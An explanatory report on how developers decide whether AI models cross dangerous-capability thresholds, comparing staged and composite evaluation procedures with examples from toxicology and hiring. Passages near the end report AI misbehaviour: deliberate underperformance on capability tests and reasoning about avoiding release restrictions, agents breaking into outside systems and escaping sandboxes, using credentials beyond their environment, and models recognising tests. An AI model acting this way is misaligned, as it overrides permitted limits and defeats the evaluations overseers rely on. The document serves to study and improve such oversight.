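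With nine people in each group, evaluators have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the scores. Anthropic also used a fivefold improvement as a yardstick, but participants without Claude scored about 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would have meant an impossible score of 125 per cent. The yardstick therefore could not flag any result. Anthropic knew about this ceiling and measured the effect in other ways too.

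Anthropic had clearly ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, because the model had greater knowledge of biology and greater ability to use it. The company called its new safeguards provisional and said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It also had a practical reason to launch early under the stricter standard, which was to develop and test the protections before it needed them.

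Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time as Claude Opus 4, and gave it only the ordinary safeguards. The test results could therefore distinguish two models from the same family, although they could not show whether Opus 4, the stronger one, had crossed the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small gains

Two months later, OpenAI had to decide about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI compared the model with human experts and with its earlier models, and the results conflicted.

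| Test | Compared with other models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best score | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on practical know-how | Some benefit from browsing | Above 63%, the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but below their consensus score of 80% |
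| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 | No comparison given |

The last result came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It is suggestive at best, because an agent no better than o3 would still get at least four questions right about one time in 20 if every question were equally hard. In two of SecureBio's other tests the agent did worse than o3, apparently because during the testing period it had started answering after a few seconds of reasoning. Low scores of that kind are weak evidence of what the model can do.

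Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most, because it made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Another group of specialists tested whether the model could help design new threats and rated none of the results "Critical".

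None of this showed that the model had the "High" capability, which concerns novices. OpenAI said it made the decision because the model improved slightly on predecessors that were "already on the cusp" of the threshold. Each recent gain looked minor, but together they could have taken the model past it. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could guide a novice to severe harm.

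This reasoning protects against the error that comes from comparing each model only with the one before it. It also makes the verdict hard to check, because OpenAI did not say how much cumulative improvement would be enough. For a later biology test, it did publish an indicative threshold of 36.4 per cent, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. With so few experts, that figure depends on the scores of two or three of them.

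As a precaution, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 per cent of the time on the test of practical know-how, so its published score understated its ability.

OpenAI has applied the precautionary designation to later models, including gpt-5-thinking. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still described its models as "treated" as "High" in biology. By November, OpenAI had *determined* that the two GPT-6.2 models met the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that scores on the relevant biology tests had fallen slightly from the previous model's, so the firmer wording does not reflect a jump in the results.

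### What a laboratory trial adds

The best available check on the biological verdicts of mid-2025 is the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI models of the mid-2025 generation and measured how many completed a series of laboratory tasks. With AI, 5.2 per cent did so, compared with 6.6 per cent without it.

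Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had at most about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result.

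The trial counts against inferring from written tests that a novice with a model would perform like a novice with a specialist at hand. Models of that period matched or beat many specialists on written tests of diagnosing laboratory problems, but most people in both groups of the trial failed, so knowing the answer was evidently not the only obstacle.

The trial does not show that the two precautionary designations were false alarms. Each company had said only that it could not rule out that its model gave novices decisive help, and the trial's interval, which reaches 2.8, does not rule this out either. The trial measured complete success, but a model that helps people with only part of the work may still matter to a group with other sources of help. It also left out the graduate students who OpenAI's experts thought would gain the most. The result came seven months after the decision about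 ChatGPT agent, and both companies had released stronger models by then.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and three necessary tests

OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is the clearest published use of the all-flags rule. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a test that had its own threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

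OpenAI described passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for "High" capability. One test covers only web applications, another uses attack paths its designers scripted in advance, and the third takes place in a network without active defenders. Once a model had passed all three, OpenAI had no other test that could rule out "High" capability, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

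| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench (web vulnerabilities, for consistency) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (simulated networks) | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* rated GPT-5.2-Codex below "High", and OpenAI later explained that the model lacked the necessary consistency. If CVE-Bench was the test it failed, the two models' different ratings depended on a gap of only three percentage points. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so that gap is about three attempts out of 102. If the models were equally good and the attempts independent, the newer one would still score at least this much higher about one time in four.

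The Cyber Range gain is larger, but a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in any of 16 attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass 56 per cent of the time. The test is therefore better suited to showing that an attack is possible than that the model can repeat it.

Irregular, an AI security company, ran its own tests and got results that would have supported a different verdict.

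| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

On these figures, GPT-5.3-Codex was no stronger overall than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as "High". The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Under a procedure that also required a flag from Irregular, OpenAI would have cleared the model. OpenAI's reviewers had these results and still chose to treat the model as "High" as a precaution.

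The announcement dropped the distinction between a finding and a precaution. OpenAI's documents disclaimed "definitive evidence", but Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Anyone who counts crossed thresholds from public statements will mix findings with precautions.

### Automated AI research

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The announcement included no score or cut-off. Anthropic conceded that ruling the capability out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

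This happened two weeks before Anthropic rewrote the policy, so version 2.2 and its precautionary rule still applied. Under the same version, Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 as over the threshold because of doubt about its capabilities in biology. Anthropic may have had less doubt about Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders cannot compare the two cases. It did take a partial precaution by publishing a sabotage risk report, which met much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

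The replacement threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, soon became contentious too. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, concluded in early November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not cross the threshold.

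Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He gives METR's estimate of the acceleration as about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two close in capability. These figures would mean that Anthropic had failed if it had to rule out a doubling, but 1.9 falls just short if someone had to demonstrate one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which of these requirements is the default, which the current policy does not specify.

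Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

In the same month, OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on one of its own models, rating GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). This does not mean that Astra was more capable than Anthropic's model, because OpenAI defined "High" in February as matching a good mid-career research engineer, which a model could do without doubling the pace of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests that bear on each threshold from those run only for information.

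### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic distinguishes help with known weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). A model reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but the Mythos version has looser safeguards for vetted users. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions put the model above CB-1 but below CB-2.

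Three weeks later, Anthropic used a bottleneck argument of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes to reach its verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. It found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model.

More figures are available for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic cleared in November. Teams used the model on harmless research problems for up to 16 hours, and specialists graded their reports. Mowshowitz quotes these results:

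- The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished in time without it.
- No report by any team so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so the model sped up the work more than sevenfold. An average of speed and quality would have risen sharply. Anthropic gave priority to the poor feasibility scores and errors of judgement, which is reasonable if judgement is what a weapons programme lacks. This choice is less reassuring about a group that already has one good scientist and needs to save time.

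Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that outsiders don't know what score would have reversed it. He doubts that the method would catch the model that finally overcomes these weaknesses. OpenAI addressed the same worry about small steps by designating ChatGPT agent early. Anthropic has so far placed its models below the threshold, although it applies the same expanded biological safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5 as to the Fable models.

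### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI issued two verdicts on Astra 25 days apart. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" capability threshold, and it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

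By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in one piece of browser software. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it then broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system.

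These results come close to what the threshold describes, so few of the objections that weaken biological tests apply to them. Applying the threshold still takes judgement, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. Later evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers. It reported using the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

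Britain's AI Security Institute ran a more independent test on a simulated corporate network that human experts had spent five months building and securing. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 full attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These results fit the "Critical" rating for the Astra models and the lower "High" rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the network had no active defenders, and a technical error gave the models more initial access than intended.

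### Has any developer documented a miss?

None of these developers has reported clearing a model and later finding that it had the capability when it was cleared. That is weak evidence that no such error has occurred. For biological weapons, only an attack or a full-scale experiment that nobody can ethically run would show whether a model had the capability. A precautionary designation is also hard to test, because the safeguards that come with it are meant to stop anyone from using the capability. Cyberattacks are the exception, because evaluators can observe whether a model breaks into a protected system, and outsiders can confirm the flaws it found.

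There is some reason to suspect that past decisions missed dangerous capabilities. If GPT-5.3-Codex really had the "High" capability, GPT-5.2 Thinking may have had it too, given its results in Irregular's tests. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated capabilities was low.

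OpenAI's verdict that GPT-5.3-Codex was below "High" for AI self-improvement is also open to doubt. OpenAI based it on scores close to those of earlier models. But Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo saw this on subjects such as biology and chemistry, so it does not show that the self-improvement scores were too low, but it does mean that low scores alone support the verdict less strongly than they appear to.

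### What the 2026 incidents reveal about earlier ratings

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved. On 9 July, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity. That rating covers automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, so a break-in by a model with that rating would not show that OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI assessed new versions of Sol and Luna in August and left the rating at "High".

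The attack showed how a model behaved, whereas a capability rating indicates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved or someone misused it. The rating does not predict whether the model will attack something nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI tests for this separately, by giving models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of tests. OpenAI recorded no such attempts by Astra, the more capable hacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore puts this test in its alignment chapter, apart from the capability assessment.

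Anthropic's models show the same divergence, having become better at finding software flaws but less likely to break out of a test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

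Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement on conduct tests may therefore come from the models recognising tests better.

The incidents led Anthropic to revise one published rating. After disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. This revision is the closest thing in these documents to an admission that an earlier verdict was too favourable, and it concerns how the models behave.

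A second incident at OpenAI occurred during training, too early for even a correct release decision to prevent it. On 20 September, a research model got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

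## How can the two kinds of procedure be compared?

The most direct way to compare the procedures is to apply both to the same models, count each one's misses and false alarms, and weigh these against the cost of testing. Toxicologists have compared rules for combining safety tests in this way, using substances whose effects they already know. Evaluators of AI models have few models whose dangerous capabilities are already known. They could create some, and also check a random share of the models that a staged procedure clears.

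### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison requires applying both procedures to the same models. A developer that switched from a staged procedure to a holistic one could not simply compare error rates before and after, because the later models would be more capable and more of them would be near a threshold.

Both procedures should also use the same evidence. If a panel does better than a composite score after reading red-team reports that the score leaves out, the reports may explain the difference. Staged procedures are a special case because they are designed to collect less evidence. Evaluators can still give both procedures access to the same tests and the same budget, and use whatever the staged procedure saves for something useful, such as more attempts at each test.

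Evaluators need either to set both procedures to the same false-alarm rate, as in the earlier examples, or to state how serious each kind of error is. They also need a verdict for every model, because a procedure that can return "inconclusive" will look more accurate than it is if the comparison leaves out those cases.

### The expected cost of a procedure

If evaluators can put a cost on each error, they can reduce the comparison to one number for each procedure:

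expected cost per model = π × (1 − s) × M + (1 − π) × (1 − p) × F + T

Here π is the prevalence (the share of models that are dangerous), s is the procedure's sensitivity, and p is its specificity. M is the cost of a miss, F is the cost of a false alarm, and T is the average cost of testing a model.

In the earlier example, dangerous models score 1.5 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on each of two independent tests. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, every model takes the first test, and evaluators set each procedure to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless models. All procedures then produce the same number of false alarms and use the same number of first tests, so the choice between them depends only on how many dangerous models each one misses and how many second tests it requires.

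| Procedure | Misses | Second tests | Cheapest if a miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-flags sequence | 40.7 | 278 | Fewer than 31 second tests |
| Sum of scores, only for models above 0 on the first test | 32.0 | 543 | 31 to about 1,300 second tests |
| Sum of scores for every model | 31.7 | 1,000 | More than about 1,300 second tests |

If a miss counts as much as 100 second tests, the totals are equivalent to about 4,350, 3,750 and 4,170 second tests, so the procedure in the middle row has the lowest total. Testing every model twice prevents only about one more miss for every 280 dangerous models, which is worthwhile only if misses are very harmful.

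Misses may well be costly enough to justify complete testing. If the second test is a trial that costs $100,000, complete testing is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about $130 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so even if only one miss in a thousand led to such harm, the average miss would cost more than $130 million. But if only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the two break-even points would rise to about 320 and 14,000 second tests, because evaluators would run nearly as many tests to prevent a tenth as many misses.

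Nobody knows M precisely, but evaluators only need to agree on whether it is above or below a break-even point. They would also lower their thresholds as M rose, so a full comparison would give each procedure the thresholds that minimise its own expected cost. The harder problem for a holistic panel is finding s and p, which evaluators cannot calculate from a formula and have to measure on models whose true status is known.

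### Three rules for the same chemicals

Regulators need to know whether a chemical causes skin sensitisation, an allergy that develops after contact with the skin. Laboratory tests can replace experiments on animals, but each test measures only one step in the development of the allergy, so toxicologists combine several. In what they call a "defined approach", they use a fixed set of tests and reach a verdict by a fixed rule, without expert judgement.

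*Non-Animal Methods to Predict Skin Sensitization (II)* (Kleinstreuer, Hoffmann et al., 2018) applied six defined approaches to data on 128 substances. The approaches included consensus rules, decision trees and neural networks, and several did at least as well as the standard mouse test when compared with both animal and human data.

Strickland, Truax and colleagues (2022) report results for each product in *Application of Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitization to Agrochemical Products*. They tested 27 agricultural products, 12 of which had caused sensitisation in earlier animal studies, and compared a majority rule, a sequence and a summed score. Under the majority rule, a product's classification is the result on which at least two of three laboratory tests agree. The sequence starts with a test on immune cells, and if that is negative, a second test measures how strongly the product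 binds to protein fragments. A product is classed as a sensitiser if either test is positive, so this is an any-flag rule. The summed score adds points for the strength of the reaction in the same two tests and one point for a positive software prediction.

| Rule | Sensitisers caught | Harmless products cleared | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 8 |
| Any-flag sequence | 11 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 0 |
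| Summed score | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 | 3 |

The majority rule looks best overall, but it left eight products unclassified, mostly because results were too close to a test's cut-off. If a regulator treated those eight as sensitisers, the rule would catch 11 of the 12 sensitisers and clear 6 of the 15 harmless products. It would miss as many sensitisers as the sequence but raise three fewer false alarms. If the regulator treated the eight as harmless, the rule would catch 9 of the 12 sensitisers and clear 12 of the 15 harmless products, reducing false alarms from nine to three.

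The three rules also use different tests, so these results do not show how much of the difference comes from the rule itself. For 25 of the products, all three laboratory tests gave a result. Applying different rules to those same results, and counting borderline results at face value, gives a cleaner comparison:

| Rule | Sensitisers caught, of 11 | Harmless products cleared, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
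| All-flags | 4 | 13 |
| Majority | 9 | 10 |
| Any-flag | 10 | 3 |
| Skin-cell test alone | 8 | 12 |

The all-flags rule misses seven of the 11 sensitisers, mainly because the protein test alone misses six. The any-flag rule raises false alarms on most harmless products because the immune-cell test alone flags most of them. The majority rule avoids both problems, but the best single test does about as well. With so few products, one or two different results could change which of these two does better.

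The majority rule would also save some testing. If toxicologists ran the protein test and the skin-cell test first, they would need the immune-cell test only for the eight of 25 products on which the first two disagree, and the verdicts would be the same. In the any-flag sequence, by contrast, the second test was necessary for only four of the 27 products and did not change any verdict.

### A larger set and two reference standards

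The OECD, an international organisation that issues common test guidelines, adopted the majority rule and two versions of the summed score in its Guideline 497. It reports the results of these rules on 168 chemicals that an expert group had classified from mouse studies, and on a smaller set with human data (OECD, 2026). For the summed score, the table shows the version that uses free software. The table includes the chemicals on which the rules would normally produce no verdict.

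| Method | Sensitivity, mouse data | Specificity, mouse data | Sensitivity, human data | Specificity, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 74% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Summed score | 87% | 70% | 91% | 55% |
| Mouse test | – | – | 94% | 22% |

Neither rule is clearly better when judged against the mouse data, because the summed score has higher sensitivity but lower specificity. The expected-cost formula can determine which is better for a given purpose. Among 1,000 chemicals of which 100 were sensitisers, the summed score would miss 13 fewer sensitisers than the other rule but produce 135 more false alarms, so it would be better if a miss were more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

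Against the human data, the majority rule has a much larger advantage in specificity, but this comes from only 11 harmless chemicals, of which the majority rule cleared nine and the summed score six. The choice of reference standard can therefore change which rule looks better, and the human standard, which matters more, has fewer cases.

The software prediction alone had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 73 per cent against the mouse data, slightly better than the summed score that includes it. This may be partly because the software bases its predictions on results for chemicals with similar structures. A comparison of rules should always include the best single test, because a combination that does not beat it isn't worth the extra testing.

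### Test batteries for genetic damage

Toxicologists also test whether chemicals damage genes or chromosomes, which can lead to cancer. A positive result in any one of several laboratory tests often leads to further study in animals. In 2005, Kirkland and colleagues examined a battery of three such tests, using a database of more than 700 chemicals. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, the battery detected 93 per cent of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, but about 80 per cent of the 177 that do not also tested positive at least once. On these figures, a positive result in at least one test raises the odds that a chemical causes cancer in rodents by less than 20 per cent.

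*Evaluation of the standard battery of in vitro genotoxicity tests* (Luijten, van Benthem and colleagues, 2024) gives counts that can be used to compare several rules. They include 362 chemicals with results from both a bacterial test and a test on mammalian cells. Of these, 169 had caused genetic damage in animal studies and 193 had not.

| Rule | Misses, of 169 | False alarms, of 193 |
|---|---|---|
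| Bacterial test alone | 55 | 85 |
| Mammalian test alone | 17 | 73 |
| All-flags | 59 | 44 |
| Any-flag | 13 | 114 |

The bacterial test usually comes first, and in an all-flags sequence 55 of the 59 misses would then occur at that test. The any-flag rule catches four more harmful chemicals than the mammalian test alone but raises 41 more false alarms. If the two tests had missed harmful chemicals independently, the any-flag rule would have missed five or six instead of 13.

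Luijten and colleagues also fitted a weighted formula to the data. It weights the mammalian test more than eight times as heavily as the bacterial one, so the mammalian result determines the outcome whenever the two differ. The best composite therefore leads to the same decisions as the mammalian test alone. The same may be true in evaluations of AI models if one test is much more informative than the others.

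### Successive hurdles in hiring

Employers face a similar choice. They can add up an applicant's scores, or set successive hurdles and reject the applicant at the first failure. Hurdles correspond to the all-flags rule, with "hire" in place of "dangerous".

Ock and Oswald (2018) compared summed scores with hurdles in a computer simulation of hiring. Selecting people by summed scores led to better expected job performance and, in most conditions, higher overall value after costs. Hurdles cost less because only some applicants take every test.

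*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a guide to statistical software, gives an example in which hurdles are the better choice. An employer fills 100 jobs from 500 applicants. Under the guide's assumptions, giving everyone all four tests costs 1,000 per applicant. With hurdles, everyone takes three inexpensive tests, at 100 per applicant, and only the best quarter take the fourth, at 900 each. Hiring by the summed score improves job performance by just 0.017 standard deviations, worth about 100,000 in total, but testing costs 337,500 more. Hurdles therefore leave the employer about 237,000 better off. The result would reverse if differences in job performance were worth about 3.4 times as much. Similarly, the case for complete testing of AI models is stronger when missing a dangerous capability would do more harm.

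Employers can also mix the methods. *Multi-stage selection strategies* used simulation to compare 14 selection rules for a firm with two tests. One rule screens applicants on the first test and then selects on the sum of both, like the procedure in the middle row of the cost table above. The rules led to markedly different job performance. The value of an extra test may also depend on the rule. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines when hurdles and a weighted sum would lead an employer to different conclusions about that value.

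These studies show when each method should do better if their assumptions are right. They are weaker evidence about AI evaluation than the chemical comparisons are, because simulated applicants have whatever abilities and test errors the researchers give them. The decisions also differ, because an employer ranks applicants for a fixed number of jobs, while a developer has to judge each model against a threshold and may find that all or none of its models are dangerous.

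### What AI evaluation lacks

To check the tests, the skin-sensitisation studies needed a reference standard, an accepted classification of each chemical. Producing it took a lot of work. An expert group began in early 2018 and needed until 2021 to agree on the data and the guideline (OECD, 2021). The group accepted a negative mouse result, for example, only if researchers had tested the chemical at a concentration of at least 50 per cent or had a good reason for stopping lower. Using such criteria, it classified 135 chemicals as sensitisers and 33 as non-sensitisers.

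The result was still imperfect. *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* notes that only 56 of the 168 chemicals have an unambiguous human classification. The mouse test, which supplied the main standard, agreed with human tests on only 22 per cent of the chemicals those tests had found harmless. When the OECD experts relaxed their criteria for calling a chemical harmless, the measured specificity of all three defined approaches fell markedly, although the tests and rules had not changed.

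AI evaluators lack even an imperfect standard of this kind for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, successful break-ins could supply the dangerous cases, but a failed attempt would not show that a model is harmless.

Capability evaluators also have few independent cases. Toxicologists can test hundreds of chemicals with different structures, while a developer's models often share training data and methods, and many are versions of one another. Ten versions of one model may all have the same undetected ability, so their results provide much less evidence than results from ten independent cases.

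Comparing rules takes many cases because the rules often agree. In the two-score example, the summed score catches nine percentage points more of the dangerous models than the all-flags rule. Even if evaluators apply both rules to the same models, they need about 160 dangerous ones for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, because only the roughly 17 per cent on which the rules disagree provide evidence about which rule is better.

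A chemical has the same properties in every laboratory, but an AI model's test results depend on how its capabilities are elicited. Comparisons of the two kinds of procedure therefore have to use the same model and the same elicitation methods, and developers may need to repeat the comparisons as models change.

### Replaying past evaluations

Developers could begin with data they already have, which requires no new tests and exposes nobody to danger. If they kept the results of every test on every model, they could apply an all-flags rule, an any-flag rule and several composites to the same results. They would learn how often the verdicts differ, which tests cause the differences and how much testing each rule would have saved.

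Without a reference standard, a replay cannot show which verdict was right. But it can show, for instance, that the choice of rule would have affected the verdict on only one model in 30, or that one test accounts for nearly all the disagreements. Reviewers could then look more closely at the models on which the verdicts differ instead of arguing about the procedure in general.

The data have to come from a procedure that did not stop early, because a composite needs the result of every test. The developer should also set the rules before looking at the data. Otherwise it can choose thresholds that happen to suit its past models, and the rule will probably do worse on new ones.

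### Models with known abilities

To measure misses, evaluators need models known to be dangerous, or a safe substitute. A developer could train several copies of one model in a harmless skill that resembles part of a dangerous one, such as correcting errors in an invented laboratory procedure, and leave other copies untrained. It would then set a threshold for the harmless skill and ask evaluators to identify the copies above it, without telling them which ones it had trained.

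The developer could give some copies a skill level just above the threshold and others a level just below it, since every reasonable procedure will classify the extreme cases correctly. It could also train some copies to underperform in tests, which would show whether a holistic panel notices clues that a formula leaves out. For a real dangerous capability, it could compare a capable model with a copy from which it had tried to remove the capability, under the security that the capable model requires.

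Such models can give misleading results. Training in one skill may raise scores on every test of it at once, while a naturally developed ability may be uneven. The tests' errors would then be correlated differently, which affects how the procedures rank. A capability that seems to be gone may also return with further training. Evaluators could reduce these problems by using several base models and training methods and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

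Pollanen gives a method for turning known cases into a guarantee about a release gate. The developer first fixes the tests, their thresholds and a short list of candidate gates, such as "pass at least 15 of 20 tests". It then applies each gate to separate samples of acceptable and unacceptable models and calculates two cautious limits. One is the highest plausible share of unacceptable models that the gate clears, U. The other is the lowest plausible share of acceptable models that it clears, L. If there are Ω unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, the share of cleared models that are acceptable is at least:

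L ÷ (L + Ω × U)

The developer can choose the most lenient gate on the list that meets its target. To account for the choice among J gates, Pollanen divides the permitted error rate by 2J for each limit. The calculation does not require normal distributions or a particular correlation, so it should also work for composite scores if the developer fixes the formula in advance.

The method needs a very large number of cases if the target is strict. Suppose there are 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one, the developer wants 99 per cent of cleared models to be acceptable, and the list has 20 gates. Even if a gate clears at least 30 per cent of the acceptable models, the developer must test it on about 221,000 unacceptable models, and it must clear none of them.

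A modest claim needs far fewer unacceptable models. If the list has two gates, acceptable and unacceptable candidates are equally common, the target is 90 per cent and the gate keeps at least half of the acceptable candidates, the same formulas require 77 unacceptable models, and the gate must again clear none of them. A developer could deliberately train that many small models, but Pollanen warns that versions from one training run do not automatically count as independent. The sample must also resemble the models that the gate will face, which is hard to ensure when every new generation is more capable.

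Ordinary benchmark tables cannot replace known cases because, as Pollanen points out, nobody has labelled the models as acceptable or unacceptable, so the tests' error rates cannot be identified from the scores. The tables may also exaggerate how far the tests' errors overlap. Strong models do well on most benchmarks and weak ones badly, so scores are correlated across the whole group even if the tests' errors on dangerous models are unrelated.

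### Why testing only flagged models is misleading

In a staged procedure, evaluators usually run the expensive tests only on models that an earlier test has flagged. If they use the expensive results to measure the earlier test's accuracy, they will overestimate its sensitivity, because they never find the dangerous models that it missed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a quiz flags 60 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 60 dangerous and 180 harmless models, and a thorough second test classifies all 240 correctly. The quiz flagged every dangerous model that the second test identified, so its sensitivity appears to be 100 per cent. The 40 dangerous models it missed are among the 760 that nobody tested further.

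Suppose the evaluators also give the thorough test to a random 10 per cent of the cleared models. They should find that about four of these 76 models are dangerous. Each sampled model represents ten cleared models, so the evaluators estimate that the quiz missed about 40 dangerous ones.

| Models given the thorough test | Estimated sensitivity of the quiz | Estimated specificity of the quiz |
|---|---|---|
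| Flagged models only | 100% | 0% |
| Flagged models and a random 10% of the rest, counted equally | 94% | 29% |
| The same models, with each cleared one counted ten times | 60% | 80% |

The last row is correct on average, but it is based on only four cases. If evaluators found exactly four, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. They could get a better estimate from the same number of tests by selecting more of the models that scored just below the quiz's threshold, where misses are more likely. Every cleared model needs some chance of selection, and each selected model should be weighted by the inverse of that chance.

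The problem can affect any data that come from staged testing. Luijten and colleagues suspected that bacterial test results had influenced which chemicals researchers studied later, and therefore which appeared in the database. Their checks found no sign of a strong bias. Employers have a similar difficulty because they see how well people perform only if they hire them.

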